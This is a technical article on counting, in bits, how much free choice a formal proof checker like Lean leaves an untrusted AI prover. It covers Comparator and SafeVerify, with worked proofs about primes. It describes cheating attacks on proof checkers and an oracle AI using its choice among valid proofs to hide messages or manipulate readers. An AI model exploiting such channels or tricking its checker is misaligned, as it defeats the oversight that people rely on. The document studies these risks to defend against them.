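# Estimating how many bits of free choice a valid formal proof or verified program contains

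## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves to the prover

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step. The check settles whether the proof establishes its statement, but most theorems have a great many correct proofs, and the prover chooses which one to deliver. More and more formal proofs come from AI systems, and a system that nobody has good grounds to trust could use this choice as a means of influence that the check does not rule out. The system's free choice, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of valid proofs that it could deliver and a reader could tell apart. Computer programs that come with a proof of their own correctness raise the same question of how much choice the check leaves open.

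A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean, and the research group Epoch AI uses it in its benchmarks of open problems. The prover is the AI system that supplies the proof or program, and the person asking for the proof or program does not trust the prover.

### From tactic script to verdict

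*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) introduces Lean with a very small theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. Here is one way to state and prove it.

```lean
theorem small_bound (a b c : Nat) (hab : a ≤ b) (hbc : b ≤ c) :
    a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

Everything up to the word `by` is the statement. It introduces the three numbers, gives the two assumptions the labels `hab` and `hbc`, and ends with the conclusion. The last two lines are the tactic script, the commands from which Lean builds the proof. The first command proves an intermediate claim, a ≤ c, from the library lemma `Nat.le_trans` (if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z) and labels it `hac`. The second finishes the proof with another library lemma, by which any number at most c is also at most c + 1.

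Lean runs these commands and assembles from them a single expression, the proof term. Lean users call this step elaboration. For the script above the term looks roughly like this, without the details that Lean fills in by itself:

```lean
(fun hac => Nat.le_succ_of_le hac) (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

The left half is a function that takes a proof of a ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c + 1. The term applies this function to the right half, which is a proof of a ≤ c. Lean treats every statement as a type, as in programming, and every proof as a program of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the program has the type it declares. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, makes this check and accepts or rejects the term. The tactics never reach the kernel, so the worst a faulty tactic can normally do is produce a term that the kernel rejects. Programmers can therefore make tactics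 as elaborate as they like.

The same theorem has a proof without the intermediate claim. Its script is one line:

```lean
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

The term is now the bare combination of the two lemmas, which is also what remains of the first term once the proof of a ≤ c takes the place of the label `hac`. A third script is a single word:

```lean
  omega
```

`omega` is a tactic for arithmetic. The script's author names no lemmas; `omega` derives the conclusion and writes the derivation into the proof term as a certificate, which the kernel checks like any other derivation. Even for a claim this small, the certificate is much longer than the two lemmas used in the other proofs. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, has recently moved from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, which handles the same class of problems, as Aryal notes. Using `lia` gives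 a fourth script. A fifth would first go from `b ≤ c` to `b ≤ c + 1` and then bring in `a`.

The kernel accepts all of these proofs. Some take different mathematical routes, while others differ in little more than wording. For example, the label `hac` could have been `h3` or `claim`. Even a theorem that most readers would call trivial, and whose proof uses only two lemmas, leaves its author several decisions.

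### Specifications and verified programs

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and its proof checker can also check proofs about software. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. A verified program is one that its supplier delivers with a checked proof that it meets its specification. Developers have begun to use this method on production software. Lean's news page for July 2026 lists a Microsoft Research report on verifying cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library.

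Typically, the person posing the problem states a function's name and type and the property it must have, and the prover fills in the function and the proof. Lean's placeholder for the parts left blank is `sorry`. Reservoir's *Comparator* page, which documents a tool for judging untrusted Lean proofs, gives a small example. The prover must supply a natural number `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. The page gives 38 as an acceptable answer, but every larger number also meets the specification, so the prover chooses among infinitely many valid answers before choosing a proof.

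Some valid answers are useless. The same page describes a challenge in which the solver must give a verdict, true or false, on the Riemann hypothesis, in the form of a proposition equivalent to it. A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence immediate and passes every automatic test. The maintainers therefore require a further check, possibly by a human, for any solution that fills in a definition. A sharper specification would rule out such useless answers. For `large`, specifying "the smallest number above 37" would remove the choice of answer but still leave the choice of proof.

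### What the checking tools test

For everyday work, Lean's editor marks a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, which protects an honest author against mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious attempts, it recommends stronger checks: listing the axioms behind a theorem, rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel, and, in high-risk cases, using Comparator, which it calls the gold standard.

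Comparator starts from a trusted file containing the statement and a file from the prover containing the same statement with a proof. It compiles each in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm malicious code can do, and exports the result. It then runs three checks. First, the prover's statement must be identical to the trusted one, including every definition it depends on. Second, the proof may use only permitted axioms, which in practice means the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Third, Comparator replays the whole submission through the kernel without relying on anything from the prover's own run.

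Each test is meant to prevent a particular kind of cheating. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) accept an AI's solution only if Comparator passes it. They describe the attacks this prevents. A prover might prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a notion in the conjecture to make the conjecture trivially true, declare the result as an axiom, or slip a bad proof term past the kernel during compilation. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

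SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same job. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, the tool compares two compiled files, a target and a submission. For every theorem and definition in the target, the submission must contain one with the same name, kind and type. The submission must also repeat the body of any definition the target gives in full, but the prover chooses the body where the target leaves it blank. SafeVerify also replays both files through the kernel and allows the same three axioms. It rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, because a program that loops forever could otherwise pass for one of the right type.

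SafeVerify and Comparator agree closely. Adamczewski (2026) ran both on Claude Opus 4.8's submissions to *OEIS Open*, a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. SafeVerify counted 147 conjectures as solved, and Comparator counted 144. Comparator's count leaves out five of SafeVerify's solutions, because the Lean versions of those conjectures had an unusual defect, and adds two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources.

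None of the tests in either list depends on which valid proof the prover chose. Comparator and SafeVerify would return the same verdict for all five scripts for a ≤ c + 1. That verdict is one bit, a yes or a no, while the file being checked may run to thousands of lines. The omission makes sense because a checker that preferred some correct proofs to others would need a second standard besides correctness, and someone would first have to write that standard down.

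Two other gaps in the guarantee are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that the kernel may have a bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note of 28 July, reports a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, even under Comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. Such bugs can lead the checker to certify a false statement. The prover would have free choice even with a perfect kernel, so we can assume one when measuring that choice.

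The other gap is between the formal statement and the claim that people have in mind. Aryal recounts that in October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof do not match their Lean versions; one estimate needs four additional derivatives in the paper and five in the formal result. If a trusted person writes the statement, as Comparator assumes, the prover does not choose it. An AI that also writes the statement makes further choices, which a count of the valid proofs of one fixed statement leaves out.

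### Proofs from an oracle

The interest in what a prover can choose comes from an older proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe, which is to build it as an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world, and could try to do so by manipulating users through the content of their answers.

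Two years later, Armstrong (2019) used the forum post *Contest* to offer $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle. The post describes a "low bandwidth" oracle, which must choose its answer from a fairly short list. Such an oracle can still try to manipulate, but the short list gives it little room to do so. In one example, the oracle chooses which of a thousand companies will rise most in value, and its answer carries about 10 bits.

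A mathematical proof does not fit on a short list, but it can be checked without trusting the oracle. An entry by James Giammona suggested asking for the proof of an important theorem in the format of a theorem prover, and scoring the oracle by whether the software accepts it. The scoring is automatic, so there is no human judge for the oracle to flatter. The idea of having AI answers come with proofs has since spread beyond mathematics. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI return each answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with a published rule, and works through cases in tax computation, autonomous driving and recommendations. The scheme extends proof-carrying code, an earlier method in which a program travels with a proof about its own behaviour. It does not address whether the rule itself is correct, and where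 a rule permits several answers, it leaves the AI to choose among them.

One participant in the 2019 thread assumed that a true proof in a formal language could hold no hidden message. Armstrong replied that this is never a safe assumption, because a correct proof can contain unnecessary lemmas and steps that readers would have trouble telling from the necessary ones. The objection matters only for a prover with aims of its own. An untrusted prover may choose the valid proof that best serves some other end, such as its effect on a person who studies the proof or on another AI system that reads it, and the checker will still accept that proof. An honest mathematician also picks one proof out of many, but does so by habit or taste, which causes no harm.

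How much room this gives depends on the number of valid proofs, and the thread had only intuitions about that number. Another commenter thought that mathematical proofs have many degrees of freedom, and that proofs only a very advanced AI could find would often be very long. The commenter asked for an estimate of how much data a long proof can hide or, roughly, how many of the choices in presenting it are arbitrary, and also wondered whether a fixed ordering of proofs might remove these choices.

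Long proofs by machines have since become ordinary. OpenAI's library held 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean when Aryal studied it in October 2026. It was too large to compile in his laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory, so he drew 96 projects at random, which contained about 36,000 theorems. The average project in the library has about 50,000 lines. If, for illustration, the prover had one free yes-or-no decision per hundred lines, an average project would contain about 500 bits of free choice, compared with 10 bits for the oracle with its thousand companies. Five valid scripts for a theorem that takes two lines suggest that the true rate could be much higher, though several of those scripts may be essentially the same proof.

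## Defining free choice in bits

Let T stand for a question put to the prover, either a theorem to prove or a specification to meet, and let n be the greatest length of answer that the person asking will accept. V(T, n) is the set of valid outputs for T of length at most n, that is, every text up to that length that the checker would accept. If |V(T, n)| is the number of texts in this set, the free choice in bits is

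log₂ |V(T, n)|.

Each doubling of the number of valid outputs adds one bit. If only one output is valid, the free choice is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. When the prover can choose the parts of an output independently, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add, so a choice among 4 programs and then among 8 proofs gives 2 + 3 = 5 bits. The five Lean scripts for a ≤ c + 1 show that the free choice for that theorem is at least log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, if n is large enough to include them all.

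Strictly, the count should include only outputs the prover could find, and should count outputs that a reader cannot tell apart only once. Both restrictions can only lower the count, so the number of all valid outputs is an upper bound.

### Why the length needs a limit

Without a length limit, the set is normally infinite. A tactic script stays valid if its author adds a line that proves 0 = 0 and never uses the result, and the author can add any number of such lines. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2020), a cryptography paper, notes the same problem with its own measure of unpredictability, because a program free to output anything can raise the figure without limit by writing longer strings.

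The challenge to supply a number above 37 shows the effect of a length limit. If the answer may have at most ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ − 38 valid numbers, which gives 33.2 bits before the prover has chosen a proof. Each further digit adds 3.3 bits. Almost any numeral is valid here, whereas very few texts are valid proofs of a given theorem. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 texts of at most n bits, so the free choice is always below n + 1 bits. In principle a computer could find the exact figure by running the checker on each of these texts, with a time limit for each run, but this is infeasible even for a proof of a few lines.

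The length limit has to be one that somebody enforces. If a prover delivers 2,000 lines but could have delivered 20,000, the count should use 20,000.

Information theory has long measured choice by the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, called Hartley entropy or max-entropy. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov stressed that this measure needs no assumptions about probability. He also gave it a conditional form. If only some pairs (x, y) are possible, the entropy of y for a particular x is the logarithm of the number of y that can go with it. Free choice is this conditional entropy, where x is the question, y is the output, and the checker determines which pairs are possible.

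Kolmogorov suggested applying the measure to translation by estimating how many Russian texts would be accurate enough translations of a given foreign one. A translator of poetry needs some of this freedom to make the lines scan and rhyme. Kolmogorov estimated that classical rhyming iambic tetrameter uses up about 0.4 bits per character, out of the 1.9 bits per character available in Russian text that only has to be grammatical. Meter and rhyme in a 1,000-character poem would then use up about 400 bits of the translator's freedom. Similarly, a proof must be faithful to the theorem, and the prover can use whatever freedom remains for another purpose.

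### Eight valid proofs

Three other quantities, also measured in bits, are easy to confuse with free choice.

| Quantity | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | log₂ of the number of valid outputs | The question and the checker |
| Shannon entropy | Average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the output delivered | The habits of one prover |
| Min-entropy | log₂(1/p) for the most probable output | The most predictable habit of one prover |
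| Kolmogorov complexity given the theorem | Length of the shortest program that prints the proof when given the theorem | One individual proof |

Suppose a theorem has eight valid proofs within the length limit. A prover produces one of them with probability 1/2 and each of the other seven with probability 1/14.

The free choice is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The favourite contributes ½ × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits to the Shannon entropy, and the other seven together contribute ½ × log₂ 14, or about 1.9 bits, for a total of 2.4 bits. The min-entropy depends only on the favourite and is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which means that an observer who knows the probabilities and gets one guess will be right with probability 2⁻¹, or one half. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* bases a theory of leaks on this interpretation.

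Min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy, which never exceeds free choice. All three are equal when the prover delivers every valid proof equally often. If the prover instead delivered its most frequent proof 99% of the time, the Shannon entropy would fall to 0.11 bits and the min-entropy to about 0.01, but the free choice would remain 3 bits because the other seven proofs would still be valid.

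A single delivery can carry more bits than the free choice. In the original example, each of the rarer proofs carries log₂(1/p) = log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, which can exceed the limit of 3 bits because that limit applies to the average.

### Short descriptions

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the prover's probabilities. Consider a program that goes through all possible texts in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, runs the checker on each, and prints the first valid proof of the theorem it was given. The program consists mostly of the checker and is the same for every theorem. The first proof in this order therefore has a complexity of at most some constant c given the theorem, however long the proof is, and a prover required to produce it has no free choice.

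To print any of the other seven proofs, the program needs only the proof's place in the order, which takes about 3 more bits. All eight complexities are therefore at most about c + 3, and c is far larger than 3. The value of c also depends on the programming language, which is why Kolmogorov thought his measure was meaningful only for large amounts of information.

The two quantities are closer for large sets. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, so if a theorem has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid proofs, fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a complexity below 990 bits. Kolmogorov stated more generally that if a short program can specify a very large set, almost all the set's members have a complexity close to the logarithm of the set's size. V(T, n) is such a set once T and n are given.

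But the proof a prover delivers need not be typical of the set. It may have a short description and still be the one, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, that suits the prover best. Conversely, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a source with only two possible messages, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, even though each message can be arbitrarily complex.

Kolmogorov saw a drawback in his definition, which ignores how long the short program takes to run. The search through all texts would usually take longer than any computer could run. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, uses Leonid Levin's version, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. If an algorithm of 10,000 bits finds a proof in 2⁶⁰ steps, that proof has a complexity of at most 10,060 bits, however long it is. For formulas of propositional logic,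 which combine true-or-false variables, Krajíček shows that the lowest such complexity among a formula's proofs closely determines how long any search for a proof must take. The measure is therefore a good guide to how hard a proof is to find, which is a separate question from how many proofs there are to choose from.

### What the prover can find

A valid output adds to the prover's choice only if the prover can produce it. Haitner and Reingold's paper gives an example in which the prover can produce almost none of the valid outputs. The example relies on a hash function, which turns a long text into a short fingerprint, and on the assumption that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. Suppose that a prover picks a 1,000-bit text at random, announces its 256-bit fingerprint, and must then supply a text that matches. The fingerprint reveals at most 256 bits, so on average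 at least 744 bits of uncertainty about the text remain. Yet the prover can supply only the text it began with, because finding another would mean breaking the hash function. In the paper's terms, the prover's accessible entropy at this step is practically zero. With unlimited computing power, it would be at least 744 bits on average.

Proofs can also be infeasible to find, even when they are short. Krajíček's example uses a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For a given output b, the formula to prove states the value of one particular bit of the input that produces b. Anyone who knows the input can write a short proof by exhibiting it and showing that no other input gives b. A method that quickly found such proofs without the input would also reveal the hidden bit, so no such method exists if the function is hard to reverse.

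Leaving out unreachable proofs lowers the estimate, possibly by a lot, but it is hard to know which proofs are unreachable for an AI that may be more capable than its record suggests. Krajíček's bound applies to any algorithm, but it grows with the algorithm's size. A large neural network takes up far more bits than the proofs it writes, so the bound excludes nothing for such a prover. An estimate that relies on the prover's limits will be too low if the prover can exceed them, and underestimating is the dangerous error. It is therefore safer to count every valid output unless there is a specific reason, such as a well-tested cryptographic assumption, to think that some proofs are out of reach.

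### What a reader can tell apart

The other restriction comes from quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a program's output. Smith divides the possible secrets into classes, one for each output of a deterministic program. An observer who sees the output learns only which class the secret belongs to. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) extends the idea to attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. If such an attacker can distinguish K classes, the system can leak at most log₂ K bits by Shannon's measure. With eight classes, the maximum is 3 bits.

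The amount of free choice in a proof also depends on which proofs the reader can tell apart. Suppose the eight proofs form four pairs, and the two proofs in each pair differ only in the label of an intermediate claim. A reader who ignores labels sees four options, so for that reader the free choice is 2 bits. A program that compares files character by character distinguishes all eight, which gives 3 bits. Someone who learns only that the checker accepted the proof can't distinguish any of them, which gives zero bits.

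Merging outputs in this way lowers the estimate, and the estimate will be too low if the reader notices more differences than assumed. If several people or AI systems will see the proof, the estimate should be for the one who can draw the finest distinctions. Smith is similarly cautious and assumes the observer knows everything that follows from the output, even what would take too much computation to work out. The differences a reader can be made to ignore depend on what happens to the proof before anyone reads it.

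### Worst case or average

Entropy describes how a prover has behaved or how someone assumes it will behave, which is weak evidence about the one answer that matters if the prover has aims of its own. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) uses a password check to show how much entropy depends on the assumed probabilities. If the password is a random 64-bit string, the outcome of the check has an entropy of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, since it is almost certain to be "wrong". If "right" and "wrong" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A strategic prover sets the probabilities of its own outputs, so only the number of possible outputs gives a limit it cannot exceed.

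An average can also hide a rare but serious event. One of Smith's programs holds a random secret, say 80 bits long. If the last three bits are all zero, the program outputs the whole secret; otherwise it outputs 1. By Shannon's measure it leaks about 10.2 bits, slightly less than a program that always outputs the last 11 bits. Yet the first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 2⁶⁹ of guessing the remaining bits. The logarithm of the number of outputs clearly distinguishes the two, giving about 77 bits for the first and 11 for the second. A prover that usually delivers routine proofs but occasionally uses its full range would look similarly harmless if measured by an average.

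Entropy also does not measure a choice that the prover always makes in the same way. An AI that always returns the same text for a given question has zero Shannon entropy and zero min-entropy. Its training may still have led it to pick that text from thousands of valid ones because of its effect on readers. The count of valid texts includes all of them.

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) adds that averages of this kind suit a channel used many times, whereas an attacker may see only one output. The paper also reports the "miracle" theorem, which uses gain functions. A gain function assigns a value to each guess an observer might make about a secret. The theorem states that, for every gain function, the leakage is at most the min-entropy capacity. This capacity is the greatest improvement, under any initial probabilities, in the observer's chance of guessing the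 secret in one try, expressed in bits. With N distinguishable outputs, it is at most log₂ N. The limit given by free choice therefore holds whatever the reader hopes to learn, although turning it into a limit on harm requires further assumptions.

Because of this caution, the count includes proofs that no prover would ever deliver, so it can far exceed the choice that any prover exercises. For a prover without aims, such as a conventional search program that breaks ties with random numbers, entropy is enough to measure how varied its proofs are, and min-entropy is enough to measure how easily someone could predict the next one. Entropy also gives a lower bound on the free choice of any prover. An observer who knew only that the prover in the example has a Shannon entropy of 2.4 bits could conclude that there are at least six valid proofs, since five would allow no more than 2.32 bits.

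## Which differences between proofs count

Whether a reader can tell two proofs apart depends on what the reader receives. That may be the script exactly as the prover wrote it, a simplified version, a list of the theorems the proof relies on, or only the checker's verdict.

The five scripts for the theorem a ≤ c + 1 become six if we add a copy of the first that calls the intermediate claim `h3` instead of `hac`. All six differ as source text, which gives log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. If software first standardizes the labels, the copy becomes identical to the original, which lowers the count to five scripts, or 2.3 bits.

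The next level is the normal form, which is the proof left when no rule from a fixed set of simplification rules applies any more. One rule removes an intermediate claim by replacing each use of its label with its proof. This turns the script that first proves a ≤ c into the one-line script, so four versions remain (2 bits). If a reader receives only the set of library results that the proof cites, the one-line script also merges with the script that goes through b ≤ c + 1, because both apply the same two lemmas in a different order. `omega` and `lia` each rely on a different set of lemmas, so three versions remain (1.6 bits). The verdict is the same for all six scripts, so it gives 0 bits.

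Six scripts are a tiny sample of the valid ones, and the levels can differ far more over the whole set. Adding an unused proof of 0 = 0 to a script makes a new text, but simplification deletes the addition, so infinitely many scripts can share one normal form. Simplification doesn't remove all padding. A proof can reach a ≤ c by combining a ≤ a with a ≤ c, and this detour stays in the normal form however often the proof repeats it, because the simplification rules usually leave library lemmas unchanged. In the set of cited results, the first such detour adds one lemma, `Nat.le_refl`, and repetitions add nothing. A library of L results allows at most 2ᴸ such sets, or L bits, even if proofs can be any length, while the number of texts and normal forms is then unlimited.

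### When two proofs are the same

The question of which differences between proofs matter goes back at least to David Hilbert, who considered adding a 24th problem to his 1900 list of 23 open problems. Thiele published the notebook entry in 2003 in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*. In it, Hilbert asks for criteria of simplicity for proofs. He also demands that anyone with two proofs of a theorem keep going until they have derived each from the other, or until it is clear which conditions and aids each proof uses. The first alternative resembles comparing the proofs' normal forms, and the second resembles comparing the results they cite.

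In 1971 Dag Prawitz conjectured, crediting the idea to Per Martin-Löf, that two formal derivations represent the same proof if and only if simplification steps, taken forwards or backwards, lead from one to the other. Where every derivation has exactly one normal form, this means that two derivations represent the same proof if and only if their normal forms are equal. Došen explains in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* that nobody should expect a formal proof of this conjecture, because the conjecture replaces an intuitive notion with a precise one.

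The logician Solomon Feferman objected that the criterion treats too many proofs as the same. Suppose one proof establishes a statement for all x and then applies it to a particular number, while another proves only the particular case. Simplification turns the first into the second, yet the first contains more information. Prawitz replied that he regarded a proof as the result of applying certain operations, rather than as a collection of sentences. For counting free choice, Feferman is right about a reader of the script, who receives the general statement, and Prawitz is right about a reader of the normal form, who does not.

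Joachim Lambek suggested a rival criterion, generality, which compares proofs by how they generalize. One can prove p from "p and p" by taking either the left copy or the right. If the premise is generalized to "p and q", the first proof yields p and the second yields q, so Lambek counted two proofs. His criterion can disagree with Prawitz's. One derivation of "p implies p, and p implies p" proves "p implies p" once and uses it twice, while another proves each half separately. They have the same normal form, but only the second generalizes to "p implies p, and q implies q". The number of distinct proofs therefore depends on the criterion, even in very simple logic.

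Došen also reports that, in the logic of "and" and "implies", adding any further general equation between proofs to Prawitz's makes all proofs of the same conclusion from the same assumptions equal. A level between the normal form and the verdict must therefore base its distinctions on something other than pure logic, such as the set of library results a proof cites.

Normal forms can also be impractically long, because they require removing every lemma from a proof, including those from the library. Straßburger notes in *The Problem of Proof Identity* that some proofs fit on a page but would be larger than the universe without their lemmas. He therefore asks that any criterion of identity be feasible to check and equate only proofs of broadly comparable size.

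### Lean's own answer

Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. *Definitional equality*, a guide for people who write Lean checkers, describes how the kernel applies this rule to two expressions. The kernel works out what each one proves, confirms that both are proofs of propositions, and compares the propositions. It never compares the proofs themselves, so any two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 count as equal.

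The rule covers only propositions. If the task is to supply a number above 37, then 38 and 39 are still different answers, but all proofs that 38 is above 37 are equal. Lean also erases propositions from compiled code, so someone who only runs a verified program receives none of the choices made in its proof, though they do receive the choice of program.

Proof irrelevance means that Lean can always exchange one proof of a statement for another. But a person or an AI that opens the file still sees which proof the prover wrote, so a theorem can have several distinguishable proofs and leave the prover a free choice among them.

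### Five proofs about primes

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) examines how much the levels differ for real proofs. It compares proofs first in a small kernel that Nikolaou built for the purpose, using 19 measures of difference, and then in Lean, using 18. Every proof in the small kernel shows that no finite set contains exactly the primes.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes assumes that a finite set contains them all, multiplies them together and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must belong to the set, so it divides two consecutive numbers, which is impossible. A second version puts this construction into a lemma and derives the theorem from it, and a third spells out one step in more detail. Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, each 1 more than 2 raised to a power of 2. No two of them share a prime factor, so any k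 + 1 of them require at least k + 1 different primes. Furstenberg's proof defines a topology on the integers in which every nonempty open set is infinite, and shows that the set {1, −1} would be open if there were finitely many primes.

Comparing the raw proof terms did not distinguish a rewording from a new argument. On a scale where 1 means identical, Euclid's proof scored 0.51 against its own lemma version, 0.50 against Goldbach's proof and 0.51 against Furstenberg's. After simplification, the lemma version was identical to Euclid's proof apart from names. The other three proofs each had their own normal form, so the five proofs give four normal forms, or 2 bits.

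Nikolaou also counted the forms each proof can take during simplification, treating forms that differ only in names as the same. The base-2 logarithm of each count gives the number of bits.

| Proof | Steps to normal form | Forms reachable | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | 7 | 128 | 7 |
| Euclid with a lemma | 7 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Euclid in finer steps | 8 | 256 | 8 |
| Goldbach | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Furstenberg | 7 | 128 | 7 |

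Seven simplifications that a prover could make or omit independently would give 2⁷ = 128 forms. In the lemma version, some steps probably become possible only after others, which would explain why it has just 10 forms. All these forms are valid proofs of the same theorem. Together the five proofs reach between 520 and 529 different forms, a choice of about 9 bits.

These figures leave out most of the choice. They include only forms that simplification can reach from one starting text, but a prover can also add detours, up to the length limit. The result therefore depends on the starting text. Euclid's proof and its lemma version have the same normal form, yet one gives 7 bits and the other 3.3. The figures also ignore the choice of names and any argument beyond these five. They are lower bounds on the choice open to a prover whose reader sees the full proof term. For a reader who sees only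 normal forms, all the versions in each row of the table count as one.

Some readers may care only about what a proof computes. Each of the five proofs can act as a procedure that takes a finite set of primes and produces a prime outside it. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs both produce 211, while Goldbach's produces 17. Nikolaou ran the proofs on all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes, and Furstenberg's agreed with Euclid's every time. Straßburger cites a related finding that removing the lemmas from Furstenberg's proof yields Euclid's. A reader who saw only the primes produced could tell apart two versions among the five, which is 1 bit.

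That figure depends on a convention. One of Furstenberg's lemmas guarantees that a set has arbitrarily large members, and Nikolaou's program for it returns the first suitable one. When he made it return the second, Furstenberg's proof no longer agreed with Euclid's on any of the 1,024 sets, and the count rose to three versions, or 1.6 bits.

### Nineteen proofs in Lean

The small kernel's library was made for the experiment, so Nikolaou repeated the study with Lean and Mathlib. He used seven proofs that there are infinitely many primes, six that the square root of 2 is irrational, and six of Gauss's formula for the sum of the first whole numbers. For each theorem he chose a base proof and wrote a second version of the same argument, a version in finer steps, and proofs that he judged similar or very different. He also made a copy of each base proof with new names, for a total of 22 proofs.

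The Lean kernel treated all 70 pairs of proofs of the same theorem as equal, as proof irrelevance requires. The other levels distinguished most of them. The table converts these results into the number of versions a reader could tell apart, with bits in brackets.

| What the reader receives | Primes | Square root of 2 | Gauss's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 8 (3.0) | 7 (2.8) | 7 (2.8) |
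| Text with standard names | 7 (2.8) | 6 (2.6) | 6 (2.6) |
| Normal form | 7 (2.8) | 6 (2.6) | 6 (2.6) |
| Mathlib theorems cited directly | 6 (2.6) | 5 (2.3) | 6 (2.6) |
| Everything the proof depends on | 6 (2.6) | 5 (2.3) | 5 (2.3) |
| Verdict | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |

In Lean, the normal forms merged only the renamed copies. Euclid's proof and its lemma version had become identical in the small kernel, but none of the three corresponding pairs in Lean did. Tactics that do the same job can build differently structured terms, for example when one script uses the `induction` tactic and another applies the induction principle directly. Automation adds further differences. The normal form of the base proof for the square root of 2 has 12,836 nodes, mostly certificates from an arithmetic tactic, while that of the reworded version has 9,673. Nikolaou's simplifier unfolded each proof's own lemmas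 but not Mathlib's, because unfolding the whole library was infeasible. Anyone who assumes that normal forms merge all rewordings would therefore underestimate the free choice in Lean.

The reworded versions did merge when compared by their dependencies. A proof's dependency closure contains every library item that it uses, directly or through other items. The closure of Euclid's proof has 5,435 items, and the version with a lemma has exactly the same ones. The reworded pairs for the other two theorems also had identical closures. Comparing axioms did not distinguish any of the proofs, because they all used the same three.

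Nikolaou wanted to know how far apart two proofs are, whereas counting versions only requires knowing whether a reader can tell them apart. The normal forms of Euclid's proof and its lemma version scored 0.90 for similarity in Lean, but a program that compares them exactly would treat them as distinct, like any other pair that differs.

His sample is small, and he chose the proofs by hand to illustrate particular kinds of difference. The bits in the table are therefore lower bounds for each level. They don't measure the fraction of all valid proofs that would merge, which could be much larger at the level of dependencies than in his sample.

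### The same argument in finer steps

The finer-step versions merged with their base proofs only at the verdict. For the primes, the finer version differs from Euclid's proof in small details, such as how it shows that a prime in the set divides the set's product. Euclid's proof does this in one step, while the finer version first writes the product as that prime times the others. This brings in a different part of Mathlib, and the dependency closure falls from 5,435 items to 3,920. Measured by shared dependencies, Goldbach's proof is more similar to Euclid's (0.88) than the finer version is (0.71), although Goldbach's uses a different idea.

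Nikolaou calls this the problem of granularity. It affects the count because simplifying a proof does not remove this kind of choice. Software can find and delete an unused lemma, but not the smaller steps that replace a single larger one, because the proof depends on them. If a proof had 50 steps that the prover could independently write in either of two ways, it would have 2⁵⁰ versions, or 50 bits of choice, even in normal form.

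Human readers may not mind such differences. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) grades how closely a Lean proof follows a textbook proof from Euclid's *Elements*, and a Lean proof can get full marks even if it splits steps into harmless smaller lemmas. Versions that differ only in this way can therefore get the same grade, though anyone who has the files can still tell them apart.

A prover who cites a theorem does the opposite and leaves out nearly all the detail. One of the seven proofs about primes cites Mathlib's version of the theorem, which the library proves by an argument like Euclid's. The closure of this proof has a similarity of only 0.66 to that of Euclid's proof. Another proof cites the theorem that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … over all primes grows without limit. The normal form of that proof has just seven nodes, but it depends on 16,247 library items. One of them, nine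 links down the chain of dependencies, is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

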